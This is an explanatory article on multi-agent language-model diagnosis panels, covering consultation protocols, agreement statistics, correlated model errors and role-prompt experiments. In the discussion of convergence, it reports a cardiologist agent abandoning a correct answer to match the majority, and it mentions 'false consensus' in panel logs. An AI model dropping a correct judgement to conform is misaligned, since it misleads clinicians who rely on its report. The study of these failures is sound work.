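# Specialist personas in multi-agent language-model diagnosis and whether their conclusions agree

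## How a panel of specialist personas reaches a diagnosis

A specialist-persona panel is a software system that has a language model write as several doctors, shows each doctor the others' analyses, and settles on a single answer to a medical question. For a patient with a cough, a fever and new confusion, the panel might contain a pulmonologist, a neurologist and a microbiologist. The approach dates from 2023 and 2024, when researchers began to copy hospital case conferences. In late 2026, researchers still adapt those early designs or compare new diagnostic systems with them. Most of the designs end the discussion when the specialists agree. How strongly that agreement supports the diagnosis depends on the procedure that produced it.

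A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to estimate which words are likely to come next in a passage. The passage it starts from, called the prompt, may contain a question, instructions or a patient's notes. The software usually picks each next word at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one.

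A persona is a role written into the prompt, such as "You are an experienced neurologist". It changes only the model's input text, not its parameters. An agent is one instance of a model with its own persona and its own view of the discussion, and the panel is the set of agents that work on one case. An agent "reads" another agent's analysis when the software pastes that analysis into its prompt, and it "votes" when its output contains an answer that the software can extract.

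### The hospital meeting behind the design

A general practitioner usually sees the patient first and refers difficult cases to a specialist. When the illness crosses specialties, the hospital convenes a multidisciplinary team. *Beyond Direct Diagnosis* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) models its system on this path. The need for a team is clearest in rare diseases, which often affect several organs at once. *RareAgents* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's job as putting the treatment steps in order and resolving conflicts between the specialists' recommendations.

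*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises reviews of cancer care which find that team discussion frequently changes a patient's management. The size of the effect varies with how complete the information is, who is on the team and how the work is organised. The same literature does not show that a team's joint decision is always correct.

At a hospital meeting, the radiologist has looked at the scans and the surgeon may have examined the patient, so each has information the others lack. In most of the simulated panels, however, every specialist receives the same written case.

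### The consultation protocol, step by step

In *MedAgents* (2023), Tang, Zou and colleagues describe the five-stage design that later systems most often adapt. They built it for multiple-choice medical exam questions and ran it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The model first receives the question and is told to sort it into five subfields of medicine. It then receives the answer options as well and names two more fields that bear on them. This produces five "question experts" and two "option experts". Each question expert receives the question and its own specialty, and is prompted to interpret the condition and point out what is most alarming or noteworthy. The two option experts then receive the question, the options and the question experts' analyses, and are told to judge each option in turn.

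In the third stage, an agent in the role of a medical assistant condenses all the analyses into a joint report. The specialists then vote yes or no on it. Any agent that votes no proposes a change, the model rewrites the report, and the panel votes again. This repeats until everyone approves or the panel has used its five attempts. Finally, an agent in the role of a medical decision maker receives the question, the options and the last version of the report, and answers with the letter of one option.

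The agents vote on a report rather than a diagnosis. The voting prompt that Tang and colleagues print contains the report, the name of the specialty, and a question about whether "your opinions" are consistent with the report. It leaves out the agent's earlier analysis, so the agent votes without a record of those opinions.

In one worked case from Tang and colleagues, a 23-year-old student has monthly spells of chest discomfort, breathlessness, shaking and sweating, and avoids leaving home for fear of having one in public. The panel of five specialist agents had to choose the best long-term medication from a set of options. The cardiology and neurology agents recommended citalopram, an antidepressant also used for anxiety. The pulmonology agent leaned towards propranolol, which slows the heart, and the psychiatry agent discussed quetiapine, an antipsychotic. The first joint report recommended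 citalopram together with propranolol, which was not among the options. The psychiatry, pulmonology and endocrinology agents approved it, but the cardiology and neurology agents did not, and the rewritten report recommended citalopram alone. The researchers present this as the panel correcting itself. It did, but the psychiatry agent, whose specialty covers panic attacks, had approved the faulty draft.

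The original protocol does not clearly record what each specialist would have answered alone, because the question experts never have to pick an option. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues (2026) changed the protocol to record these answers. Their version uses three specialists, one round of discussion and nine model calls per question. Each specialist gives an answer letter before seeing anyone else's work (the initial vote) and another after the consultation (the final vote). During the consultation, agents read each other's analyses, or a summary of them, and may change their answers. The coordinator is the agent that picks the specialists, summarises their analyses or makes the final decision.

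| Step | Who writes | Instruction, in paraphrase | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose roles | Coordinator | Name exactly three specialists relevant to this question | Question and options |
| 2. Analyse separately | Each specialist | As an experienced specialist, analyse the question, assess every option, give a letter | Question and options |
| 3. Write a joint report | Coordinator | Summarise agreement and disagreement in three to five sentences | Question, options, each specialist's letter and the opening of its analysis |
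| 4. Vote again | Each specialist | In view of the consultation, keep or update your answer and say briefly why | Question, options, the report and the opening of the agent's own analysis |
| 5. Decide | Coordinator, as a senior physician | Reply with one letter | Question, options, each specialist's final letter and the opening of its revised reasoning |

Each "opening" is at most 500 characters, fewer than a hundred words, so in this version the specialists never receive one another's full arguments. A point that appears late in a specialist's analysis, or that the coordinator leaves out of the report, does not reach the rest of the panel. Nguyen Van and colleagues also ran a variant that drops the report and puts the complete analyses into every specialist's prompt.

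### The main variants

Later designs keep the separate analyses and the shared discussion, and change who sits on the panel and who runs it.

*A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* describes Multi-Agent Conversation, in which four doctor agents, each with its own area of knowledge or style of reasoning, discuss a case while a supervisor agent coordinates. Its developers tested it on 302 rare-disease cases. *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* presents a later system with the same layout, for patients who have had surgery on a torn aorta. Its supervisor always oversees a cardiovascular surgeon, an anaesthesiologist and a neurologist. The surgeon looks at anatomy and surgical factors, the anaesthesiologist at blood flow and management during the operation, and the neurologist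 at the state of the brain and its vessels.

*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that matches the size of the team to the complexity of the case. A moderator agent, acting as a general practitioner or emergency doctor, first grades the question as low, moderate or high in complexity. A low grade sends it to a single primary care agent, which answers without discussion, so one model's estimate of difficulty determines whether a case gets a second opinion. For a moderate grade, another agent recruits a multidisciplinary team. In each round, team members indicate whether they want to speak and to whom, and if their opinions still differ, the moderator reads the exchange and writes feedback for each of them. A high grade sends the case through a sequence of teams, from initial assessment through diagnosis to final review. Each team has a lead clinician and writes a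 report that the next team builds on.

Chen and colleagues avoid letting the model invent the specialists, citing the risk of hallucination. Their system, RareAgents, instead uses a fixed pool of 41 hospital departments, which they compiled with guidance from human specialists. An attending-physician agent picks the team, and for diagnosis it picked about 12.5 specialists on average when the system ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The system receives the case as a list of symptoms, with no candidate diseases, and has to name the ten most likely diseases. Every agent can also consult diagnostic software and retrieve the five most similar past cases. An agent leaves the discussion once it has nothing new to respond to.

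The remaining variant deals with panels that fail to agree. In *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes*, Lee, Wang and Yang (2025) had a manager agent assemble five specialists to decide, yes or no, whether a patient's hospital notes pointed to heart failure, acute kidney injury or sepsis. Consensus required agreement from 80% of the panel, or four of the five. If three rounds did not produce it, the manager dismissed the team, summarised its arguments and started again with new specialists, up to twice, and then decided alone. Most panels agreed in the first round, and the average case needed between 1.01 and 1.05 panels and between 1.06 and 1.21 rounds. Since the specialists wrote their first-round answers separately, most consensus diagnoses involved no consultation, and when the first round split four to one, nobody responded to the dissenter.

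Researchers still use these designs as templates. In October 2026, Bokov and colleagues adapted the MedAgents stages to produce full written opinions on difficult published cases. Between one and five roles review a shared report for up to five rounds, and the last agent must keep any unresolved disagreement in the final opinion. Other systems depart further from the templates. In Wang and colleagues' system, each agent receives a profile of one disease and its symptoms, the agents do not communicate, and a small trained module merges their probabilities. *STAGE-Med* (2026) replaces expert roles with limits on which diagnostic actions each agent may take, on the grounds that role-based panels are prone to choosing the wrong roles and settling on a diagnosis too early. It still uses MedAgents and Multi-Agent Conversation for comparison.

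### One model in several white coats

In most of these systems, the specialists are copies of one model. Lee and colleagues ran all their specialists and the manager on Llama-3-70B. In their main evaluation, Bokov and colleagues tested eight models separately, including GPT-5.6-Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model. Each model chose the roles, wrote every specialist's opinion, and did every review and revision.

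Copies of one model can give different answers because their prompts differ or because their words are sampled at random. Tang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which allows considerable randomness, while Nguyen Van and colleagues used 0.3 for the panel. Bokov and colleagues used zero and gave every role the same case text, so a cardiologist and a neurologist on their panels had prompts that differed in little but the role name. They warn against equating a role label with validated specialisation, because most medical-agent studies create their specialists by prompting, without dedicated training or an outside test of the agent's competence.

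Personas on one model share all of its parameters, unlike human specialists who have spent years with different patients, so a fact the model never learned is probably missing from the whole panel. Nguyen Van and colleagues ran a mixed panel with a different model in each of the three roles, though one of them, Qwen3-32B, still picked the roles, wrote the report and made the decision.

### Five things "converge" can mean

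Whether the specialists converge is really five questions, and a panel can pass on some of them while failing others.

The personas' initial votes show whether they agree before consultation. If all the votes match, the panel is unanimous before any persona has influenced another. Nguyen Van et al. and Lee et al. both recorded these votes, but the original MedAgents protocol did not.

When specialist agents consult one another, they can correct a colleague's mistake or talk it out of a correct answer. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, a nephrologist agent diagnosed acute kidney injury because creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had risen from 1.3 to 1.4. It withdrew the diagnosis after reading other agents' comments that the rise fell short of the diagnostic threshold. In another case, creatinine was falling, and a cardiologist agent rightly saw no kidney injury. It then changed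 its vote "to align with the majority opinion", and the panel got the case wrong. Both panels ended in agreement, so the final votes alone would not show that one agent had corrected an error and the other had abandoned a correct answer.

Agents can choose the same answer for different reasons. In the student's case, the cardiology and neurology agents both chose citalopram. The cardiology agent attributed the spells to an anxiety disorder, for which drugs of that class are a standard long-term treatment, while the neurology agent chose it to correct a badly regulated autonomic nervous system. These two explanations are compatible, but others are not, and counting answer letters doesn't show whether the agents' reasons differ or conflict.

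A panel's average accuracy can stay the same across repeated runs even if it answers different questions correctly each time. Tang and colleagues repeated their runs five times on 300 questions and found that average accuracy barely changed. With GPT-3.5 on one exam set, for instance, it was 64.1% in a single run and 64.3% over the repetitions. Nguyen Van and colleagues measured changes on individual questions, using a Vietnamese set of 11,094 exam questions. They found that the council's answer changed on re-run in 12.4% of cases with Qwen3-32B and 7.5% with Llama-3.3-70B.

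A panel's answer to an exam question is correct if its letter matches the key, and designers of these panels usually report gains over a single model by this measure. The standard is less definite for real patients. Lee and colleagues scored their panels against the problems listed in the treating doctors' summaries, and Bokov and colleagues cite research on second opinions in which it was not always possible to establish which of two doctors had been right. Personas can also agree without independently checking the evidence. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) documents this failure, known as false consensus, in the discussion logs of such systems.

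## How agreement is measured and when it is evidence

To measure how often specialist personas agree, researchers must first decide when two diagnoses are the same. An exam-style question used to test a medical question-answering system in *SEMA-RAG* (Huang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) shows the difficulty. On day 7 of a hospital stay after a stroke, a 62-year-old man develops a fever of 38.4°C and a cough that brings up pus. His doctor hears crackles at the base of the right lung, and an X-ray shows new consolidation there (fluid or pus filling part of the lung). The options for the most likely organism are *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, *Haemophilus influenzae* and *Staphylococcus aureus*, and the reference answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*.

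This patient's stroke and the late onset of the pneumonia suggest different organisms. A stroke often weakens swallowing, so saliva and food can enter the lungs (aspiration). The passages that Huang and colleagues' system retrieved link pneumonia after a stroke to streptococci and to anaerobes, bacteria that grow without oxygen. But this pneumonia began late in a hospital stay. Doctors class pneumonia as hospital-acquired when it starts 48 hours or more after admission, and the retrieved text lists *Staphylococcus aureus* and *Pseudomonas* among the common causes from day 5 onwards. An older system, which searched only once, found passages about aspiration and about pneumonia caught outside hospital, and chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*.

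### One patient, three organisms

Suppose a panel of three personas receives this case without the four options. The neurologist persona starts from the aspiration risk and answers *Peptostreptococcus*, an anaerobe that lives in the mouth. The pulmonologist persona answers *Staphylococcus aureus*, and the microbiologist persona answers *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. These answers are invented for illustration.

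| What has to match | Neurologist | Pulmonologist | Microbiologist | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | *Peptostreptococcus* | *Staphylococcus aureus* | *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 0 of 3 |
| Class, by usual source | Aspiration | Late hospital onset | Late hospital onset | 1 of 3 |
| Class, by Gram stain | Positive | Positive | Negative | 1 of 3 |
| Antibiotic to start before laboratory results | Piperacillin-tazobactam | Piperacillin-tazobactam | Piperacillin-tazobactam | 3 of 3 |

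The three personas each name a different organism, but they could all recommend the same treatment tonight, because piperacillin-tazobactam is a broad antibiotic that usually works against all three. Grouping the organisms makes two of the answers agree, but which two depends on whether the organisms are grouped by the source of the infection or by Gram stain, a laboratory dye test that sorts bacteria by their cell wall. The agreement on treatment would end if the pulmonologist persona suspected a methicillin-resistant strain of *Staphylococcus aureus*, because it would have to add a drug such as vancomycin. It would normally also end once the laboratory identified the organism, because a doctor would then switch to a narrower antibiotic, and the three answers would lead to three different drugs.

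The exam format does some of this grouping. Neither *Pseudomonas* nor *Peptostreptococcus* is among the four options. A microbiologist persona that suspected *Pseudomonas* would probably fall back on *Staphylococcus aureus*, the only option typical of late hospital onset. Huang and colleagues' system reached the reference answer by a similar elimination. The neurologist persona might settle for *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the only streptococcus listed. A panel whose members all disagreed would then record a two-to-one majority for the correct answer. Most studies of specialist panels use multiple-choice questions, so some of the agreement they report may come from the option list.

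### Raw agreement, unanimity and kappa

Once the categories are fixed, the simplest measure is unanimity, the share of cases in which every agent gives the same answer. Raw agreement is less strict because it compares agents two at a time and reports the share of pairs that match. In another invented example, three personas diagnose ten patients, and only two organisms, A and B, are possible.

| Number of patients | Votes for A | Votes for B | Matching pairs per patient |
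|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |

The panel is unanimous on six of the ten patients, or 60%. The ten patients give 30 pairs of votes. All 18 pairs from the unanimous cases match, as do 4 from the split cases, so raw agreement is 22 out of 30, or 73%.

That looks respectable until one notices how often the personas answer A. Of the 30 votes, 22 went to A and 8 to B. Three raters who ignored the patients and answered A at random 73% of the time would still match often: both would answer A in 0.73 × 0.73, or about 54%, of pairs, and both would answer B in another 7%. Chance alone would produce 61% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually used:

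kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.733 − 0.609) ÷ (1 − 0.609), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Fleiss' kappa is the version for more than two raters.

Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on how often the raters agree. If the ten cases had contained three unanimous votes for each organism and two split votes in each direction, raw agreement would still be 73%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.47. A panel whose members rarely disagree can therefore have a low kappa if nearly every pneumonia on its ward has the same cause.

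Neither raw agreement nor kappa uses the correct answer. Three personas that give the same wrong answer as one another in every case have a kappa of 1, provided that answer varies from case to case. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measures how far models depend on one another by marking each answer right or wrong and calculating how strongly the models' errors correlate. Kohli avoids kappa because it mixes this dependence with how common each answer is.

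### Agreement as a warning signal

A hospital that used such a panel would want agreement to separate the answers it can rely on from the ones a doctor should check. The usual measure of how well a signal does this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. On a scale of 0 to 100, a perfect signal scores 100 and a coin toss scores 50.

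Suppose the laboratory later identifies the organism in all ten patients, and the majority answer is right in five of the six unanimous cases and two of the four split ones. Pairing each of the three wrong answers with each of the seven right ones gives 21 pairs. The wrong answer has lower agreement in 10 pairs, equal agreement in 9, and higher agreement in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (10 + 4.5) ÷ 21, or about 69%.

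AUROC describes the ranking as a whole, but a hospital has to choose how much agreement to require before the system answers a case. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself, and selective error is the error rate among those cases. If the invented panel answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its error rate is 30%. If it answers only when unanimous, coverage drops to 60% and selective error to one in six, or 17%. To reach 80% coverage, it would have to add two of the four split cases, picked at random because agreement doesn't rank one above another, and its selective error would be about 25%. Three votes can only be unanimous, split two to one or all different, so a panel of three has very few possible thresholds.

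*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that repeated samples from a single model can agree closely and still often be wrong. In a graduate computer science class, 53 participants put questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the results. Of those answers, 48% were wrong. Its majority answer was wrong on 52% of all the results, so deferring every answer with less than 80% agreement would have lowered the error rate by only about four points. With GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model that the participants prompted to reason step by step, the same rule would have lowered the error rate from 42% to 28%.

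Getting the same answer from a model 50 times shows only that the model strongly prefers that answer. Ding found, in a test with shuffled options, that part of the agreement on GPQA came from the position of the options. Wrong answers to medical questions can also be consistent. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored how stable 34 models' answers were over repeated runs on 200 radiology questions. Without reference material, the average stability score out of 100 was 94.9 for correct answers and 87.8 for wrong answers that could have led to serious harm.

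### What independent voters would do

The argument for trusting a unanimous panel goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than not, and each votes independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Independence means that one voter's mistake on a question doesn't make another voter more likely to get it wrong.

Suppose three voters independently answer questions with four options. Each is right 83% of the time and picks each of the three wrong options 5.7% of the time. All three are right on 0.83³, or 57.2%, of questions, and all three choose the same wrong option on 3 × 0.057³, or about 0.05%. They would therefore be unanimous on about 57% of questions, and their unanimous answers would be right about 99.9% of the time.

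Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 83% of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly when asked once with step-by-step reasoning. When Nguyen Van and colleagues had it play three specialists on the same questions, the initial votes were unanimous on 81% of questions, and 90% of those unanimous answers were correct. The personas agreed far more often than independent voters would, but their agreement was much weaker evidence that an answer was right. They were unanimous and wrong on about 8% of all questions, compared with an expected one in 1,800 for independent voters.

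The agents had not read one another's work at that point, so influence between them cannot explain the gap. It is more likely that they share errors. As an invented example, suppose the language model reliably answers 68% of the questions correctly, and on another 8% every persona gives the same wrong answer. On the remaining 24%, each persona independently gives the right answer five times in eight and each wrong option one time in eight. Every persona is still right 83% of the time, but the panel is now unanimous on 82% of questions and right on 90% of those, which is almost exactly what Nguyen Van and colleagues measured. Other mixtures would also fit the two figures, but all of them need a block of questions on which the personas tend to fail together. Role prompts did not remove that block.

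Having personas analyze a case separately prevents them from copying one another, but it doesn't ensure that their opinions are independent. Research on pooled diagnoses finds that combining independent opinions from doctors can improve accuracy, but personas run on the same model are much less independent. They may also share errors that originated with people. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests that a model trained largely on human medical writing may absorb the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians. If so, a doctor who checks the panel's answer could miss the same errors.

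Kohli expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If the errors of *k* voters have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, their votes carry about as much information as *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent votes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, three votes are equivalent to about 1.7, and no number of extra voters would bring the total above 2.6.

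The effect on unanimity was similar to that in the medical panel. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Kohli tried to account for some items being harder for everyone by grouping items according to how much the human annotators had disagreed, but this explained only 6.8% of the gap in accuracy between the real panel and a simulated independent one.

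### Different models, similar mistakes

Giving each role to a different language model helps less than one might hope, because models from different companies also make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both had answered wrongly. One leaderboard in their data covers 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Models choosing among the wrong options at random would match 33% of the time, but the real pairs matched 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

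Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs of models shared the most errors. Models from the same company shared more, but on the set with 71 models the difference was only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, and the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models in this study date from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, a panel of the strongest models of late 2026 would make fewer mistakes than the models in the study, but a larger share of those mistakes would be unanimous.

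Models also tend to share wrong answers in tests within single fields, with an exception. On a benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. In Wind and colleagues' radiology test, all three models in a panel picked the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions when they had no reference material. If three models with the study's average accuracy of 73.5% answered four-option questions independently, this would happen on about 0.2%. The exception is clinical genetics, where *CGBench* (2025) found that models that were wrong tended to give different answers. Its task was to assign detailed evidence codes,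 which allows many more wrong answers than a short list of options. Diagnosis without answer options may be closer to that task, in which case agreement on a wrong diagnosis would be rarer than the exam figures imply.

Mixing models does reduce the correlation between their errors, but that correlation is only part of what makes two models fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge whether a claim is true. If the two error rates on false claims are *a* and *b*, and the correlation between the errors is *r*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

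*a* × *b* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

If two models each had an error rate of 17% and their errors were uncorrelated, both would be wrong on 2.9% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.39, both would be wrong on 8.4%. Choosing the second model from another family might lower *r* but raise *b*, and the two effects can cancel out.

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the judgements of 15 open models from their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a text. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Nguyen Van and colleagues saw a clearer benefit from mixing models. On Vietnamese exam questions, the initial votes of three different models were unanimous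 on 39.6% of questions, compared with 72.3% for three copies of Qwen3-32B. The unanimous answers were right 86.3% of the time for the mixed panel and 79.8% for the copies. Part of this gain in accuracy may come from selection, since a panel that agrees on fewer questions tends to agree on the easier ones.

Pairwise figures can also miss the failures that matter most to a panel, those in which every member is wrong. Suppose three voters answer four questions, each voter is wrong on two of them, and each pair is wrong together on exactly one. This can happen in two ways. In the first, each pair fails together on a different question and nobody fails on the fourth, so at least one voter is always right. In the second, all three fail together on one question, and each fails alone on a different one of the remaining three. Every pairwise measure is identical in the two cases, but in the second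 the whole panel is wrong on a quarter of the questions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general version of this point and measures how large the effect is. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, compared with the little over 2% expected from the pairwise correlations, though 17 is a small count and the rate could plausibly be anything from 3% to 8%. A vote or debate that ends by choosing one of the models' answers cannot be right on such problems. Chen also gave models the GPQA science questions without the answer options, and all of them failed on the same 12.7%.

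All these calculations need an answer key, which a hospital lacks at the moment of decision. Gorbett and colleagues devised a partial check that doesn't need one. They give each model two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept both claims must share an error. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check catches 6 shared errors and misses 4. It cannot detect consistent errors, so a persona with a firm misconception about hospital pneumonia would pass it.

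### Why discussion need not produce more correct answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that there is no general reason to expect discussion to remove errors that agents share in their initial votes. In their mathematical model, discussion can change what each agent believes without changing, on average, how strongly it believes the right answer.

The model treats each agent as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. An agent with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 spread over the others gives the right answer 60% of the time. In each round, every agent sees all the agents' answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears. With three identical agents, the expected number of right answers is 3 × 0.6, or 1.8. After the update, each agent's expected chance of giving the right answer is (6 + 1.8) ÷ (10 + 3), which is still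 60%.

Any particular discussion will raise or lower the agents' belief. The table shows the effect of one round on the agents just described, and on agents that start with the same 60% belief but hold it less firmly, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Right answers among the three | How often this happens | New belief in the right answer, firm agents | New belief, loose agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 46% | 15% |
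| 1 | 29% | 54% | 40% |
| 2 | 43% | 62% | 65% |
| 3 | 22% | 69% | 90% |
| Average | | 60% | 60% |

The loose agents change their minds much more. After a round in which all three were right, they are 90% sure of the right answer, and after a round in which none was, they are 85% sure of a wrong one. In this model, they agree with each other far more often than before, but on average they are no more likely to be right. Their probability of being right is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one.

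Choi and colleagues' theorem about voting explains why a plain vote can still help. If the agents answer independently and each is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer, a vote among enough of them will almost certainly find it, even if each agent is right less than half the time. But if the model's most likely answer is wrong, adding more copies makes the vote more likely to return that wrong answer. A model that leans towards *Streptococcus pneumoniae* for the stroke patient would return it more reliably with 50 personas than with three. The theorem's guarantee also requires large groups. With four options, and the right answer ahead of the runner-up by 40% to 20%, it applies only beyond 100 agents, so the case for voting in panels of three to five rests on experiments.

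Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small open model on questions from seven test sets, comparing a vote on the first answers with the result of two to five rounds of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% accuracy and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The agents' average individual accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the theorem predicts. Much of the gap with Qwen came from arithmetic, where debate did badly. On professional medicine questions, Qwen did slightly better with debate.

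The proof rests on assumptions that a specialist panel does not fully meet. Choi and colleagues show that the result holds when the agents are identical and all see one another's answers, but can fail when they see only some of the answers. Suppose three agents sit in a line, each starts with a 50% belief in the right answer, and only the agent at one end gives it. After one round that agent's belief is still 50%, but the middle agent's is 40% and the far agent's is 25%. The proof requires the middle agent's belief to equal the average of the beliefs around it, and it no longer does. Personas also start from different prompts, so they are not identical. For agents that differ but all see one another's answers, Choi and colleagues argue that the group's pooled belief can still be a martingale, though individual agents' beliefs may rise or fall.

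The model's most questionable assumption is that agents only count answers, so that a sound argument and a bad one move a reader equally. If good arguments persuaded more often than bad ones, the average belief in the right answer would rise with discussion. Lee and colleagues' nephrologist agent did respond to a sound argument, but their cardiologist agent gave up a correct answer to match the majority, which is much closer to what the model assumes. The assumption also leaves out new evidence, such as what a panel would learn by looking up the causes of late-onset hospital pneumonia between rounds.

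Choi and colleagues tested what would happen if discussion did favour correct answers, by using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning them. Over three rounds, this raised the Qwen agents' average accuracy from 71% to 83%. A deployed system could not do this without already knowing the answers, but the result shows how much accuracy the ordinary debates lost when agents gave up correct answers.

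They also tested personas. For the medical questions, the panel included a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, all played by Qwen2.5-7B. The personas averaged 78.9% accuracy on their own. Voting reached 82.4%, and two rounds of debate, in which each persona read all the others' answers, reached 84.2%. When a central agent merged the answers, which is closer to how most medical designs produce a joint report, accuracy was between 79.8% and 80.5%. Debate produced five more correct answers than voting on the 272 questions, which is too few to show that the theorem fails for personas but enough to suggest that it should not be assumed to hold for them.

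In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept the argument and change the procedure so that its assumptions no longer apply. Each agent rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10, and agents give more weight to confident colleagues. If confidence tends to be higher when the answer is right, the expected belief in the right answer rises with each round. Models are usually overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence accurately and to use the scores of others. They also started the debates from deliberately varied answers, to make it more likely that the right one was present. Together, the changes outperformed both ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions. The proof that varied starting answers help assumes that a debate with more distinct answers is never less likely to succeed, which is close to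 the conclusion itself. The confidence result depends on scores that track correctness, but in the standard protocol that Nguyen Van and colleagues tested, each specialist learns the others' views only from the coordinator's short report, which includes no calibrated scores.

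## Experiments that change the role while the patient record stays the same

When every persona on a panel runs on the same model and reads the same case, the specialist title is often the only difference between their prompts. Researchers measure the effect of the title alone by keeping the patient record fixed, changing the role and comparing the answers.

### Emergency titles and the threshold for alarm

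In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompt's opening sentence, which began "You are a" and named the model's role. The medical roles were an emergency physician and an emergency nurse, and the physician also came in a "bold" and a "cautious" version. The comparison prompts used a "Helpful Assistant" role or no role. The model had to reply with one letter to indicate whether the patient should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care.

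The cases were 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain), and 201 milder routine cases. The five medical models were four sizes of HuatuoGPT-o1, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and Google's MedGemma-27B. They ran at temperature zero, so random word choice should not explain the differences between roles.

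The emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points in the emergency cases but lowered it by about 10 points in the routine cases. Across all cases, the two effects largely cancelled out.

The roles also made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points in the smallest model, and this probably accounts for much of the pattern. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model with no role sends 60 of 100 true emergencies and 5 of 100 routine patients to emergency care. An emergency title lowers its threshold, so it now sends 80 of the emergencies and 15 of the routine patients. Accuracy has risen by 20 points in the first group and fallen by 10 in the second, although the model may have gained no knowledge of strokes. Two personas on a panel could therefore disagree about a patient because their titles set different thresholds, even if they assess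 the evidence the same way.

Adjectives had less predictable effects than job titles. With HuatuoGPT-72B, the cautious physician sent 72% of cases to emergency care and the bold one 69%, but with MedGemma the cautious physician sent 85% and the bold one 87%.

Abdullahi and colleagues also checked whether a role changes a model's underlying preference or only what it writes. For each case, they compared the answer letter the model scored as most likely with the letter it wrote. The consistency rate is the share of readable answers in which the two match. In emergency cases, medical roles raised this rate by about 4 points for HuatuoGPT-72B and had mixed or no effects in other models. In routine cases, the rate fell by about 20 points for some of the smaller models, so the role often led them to write an answer they had not scored highest. A mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, because reasoning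 can improve on a first guess, but accuracy in the routine cases also fell.

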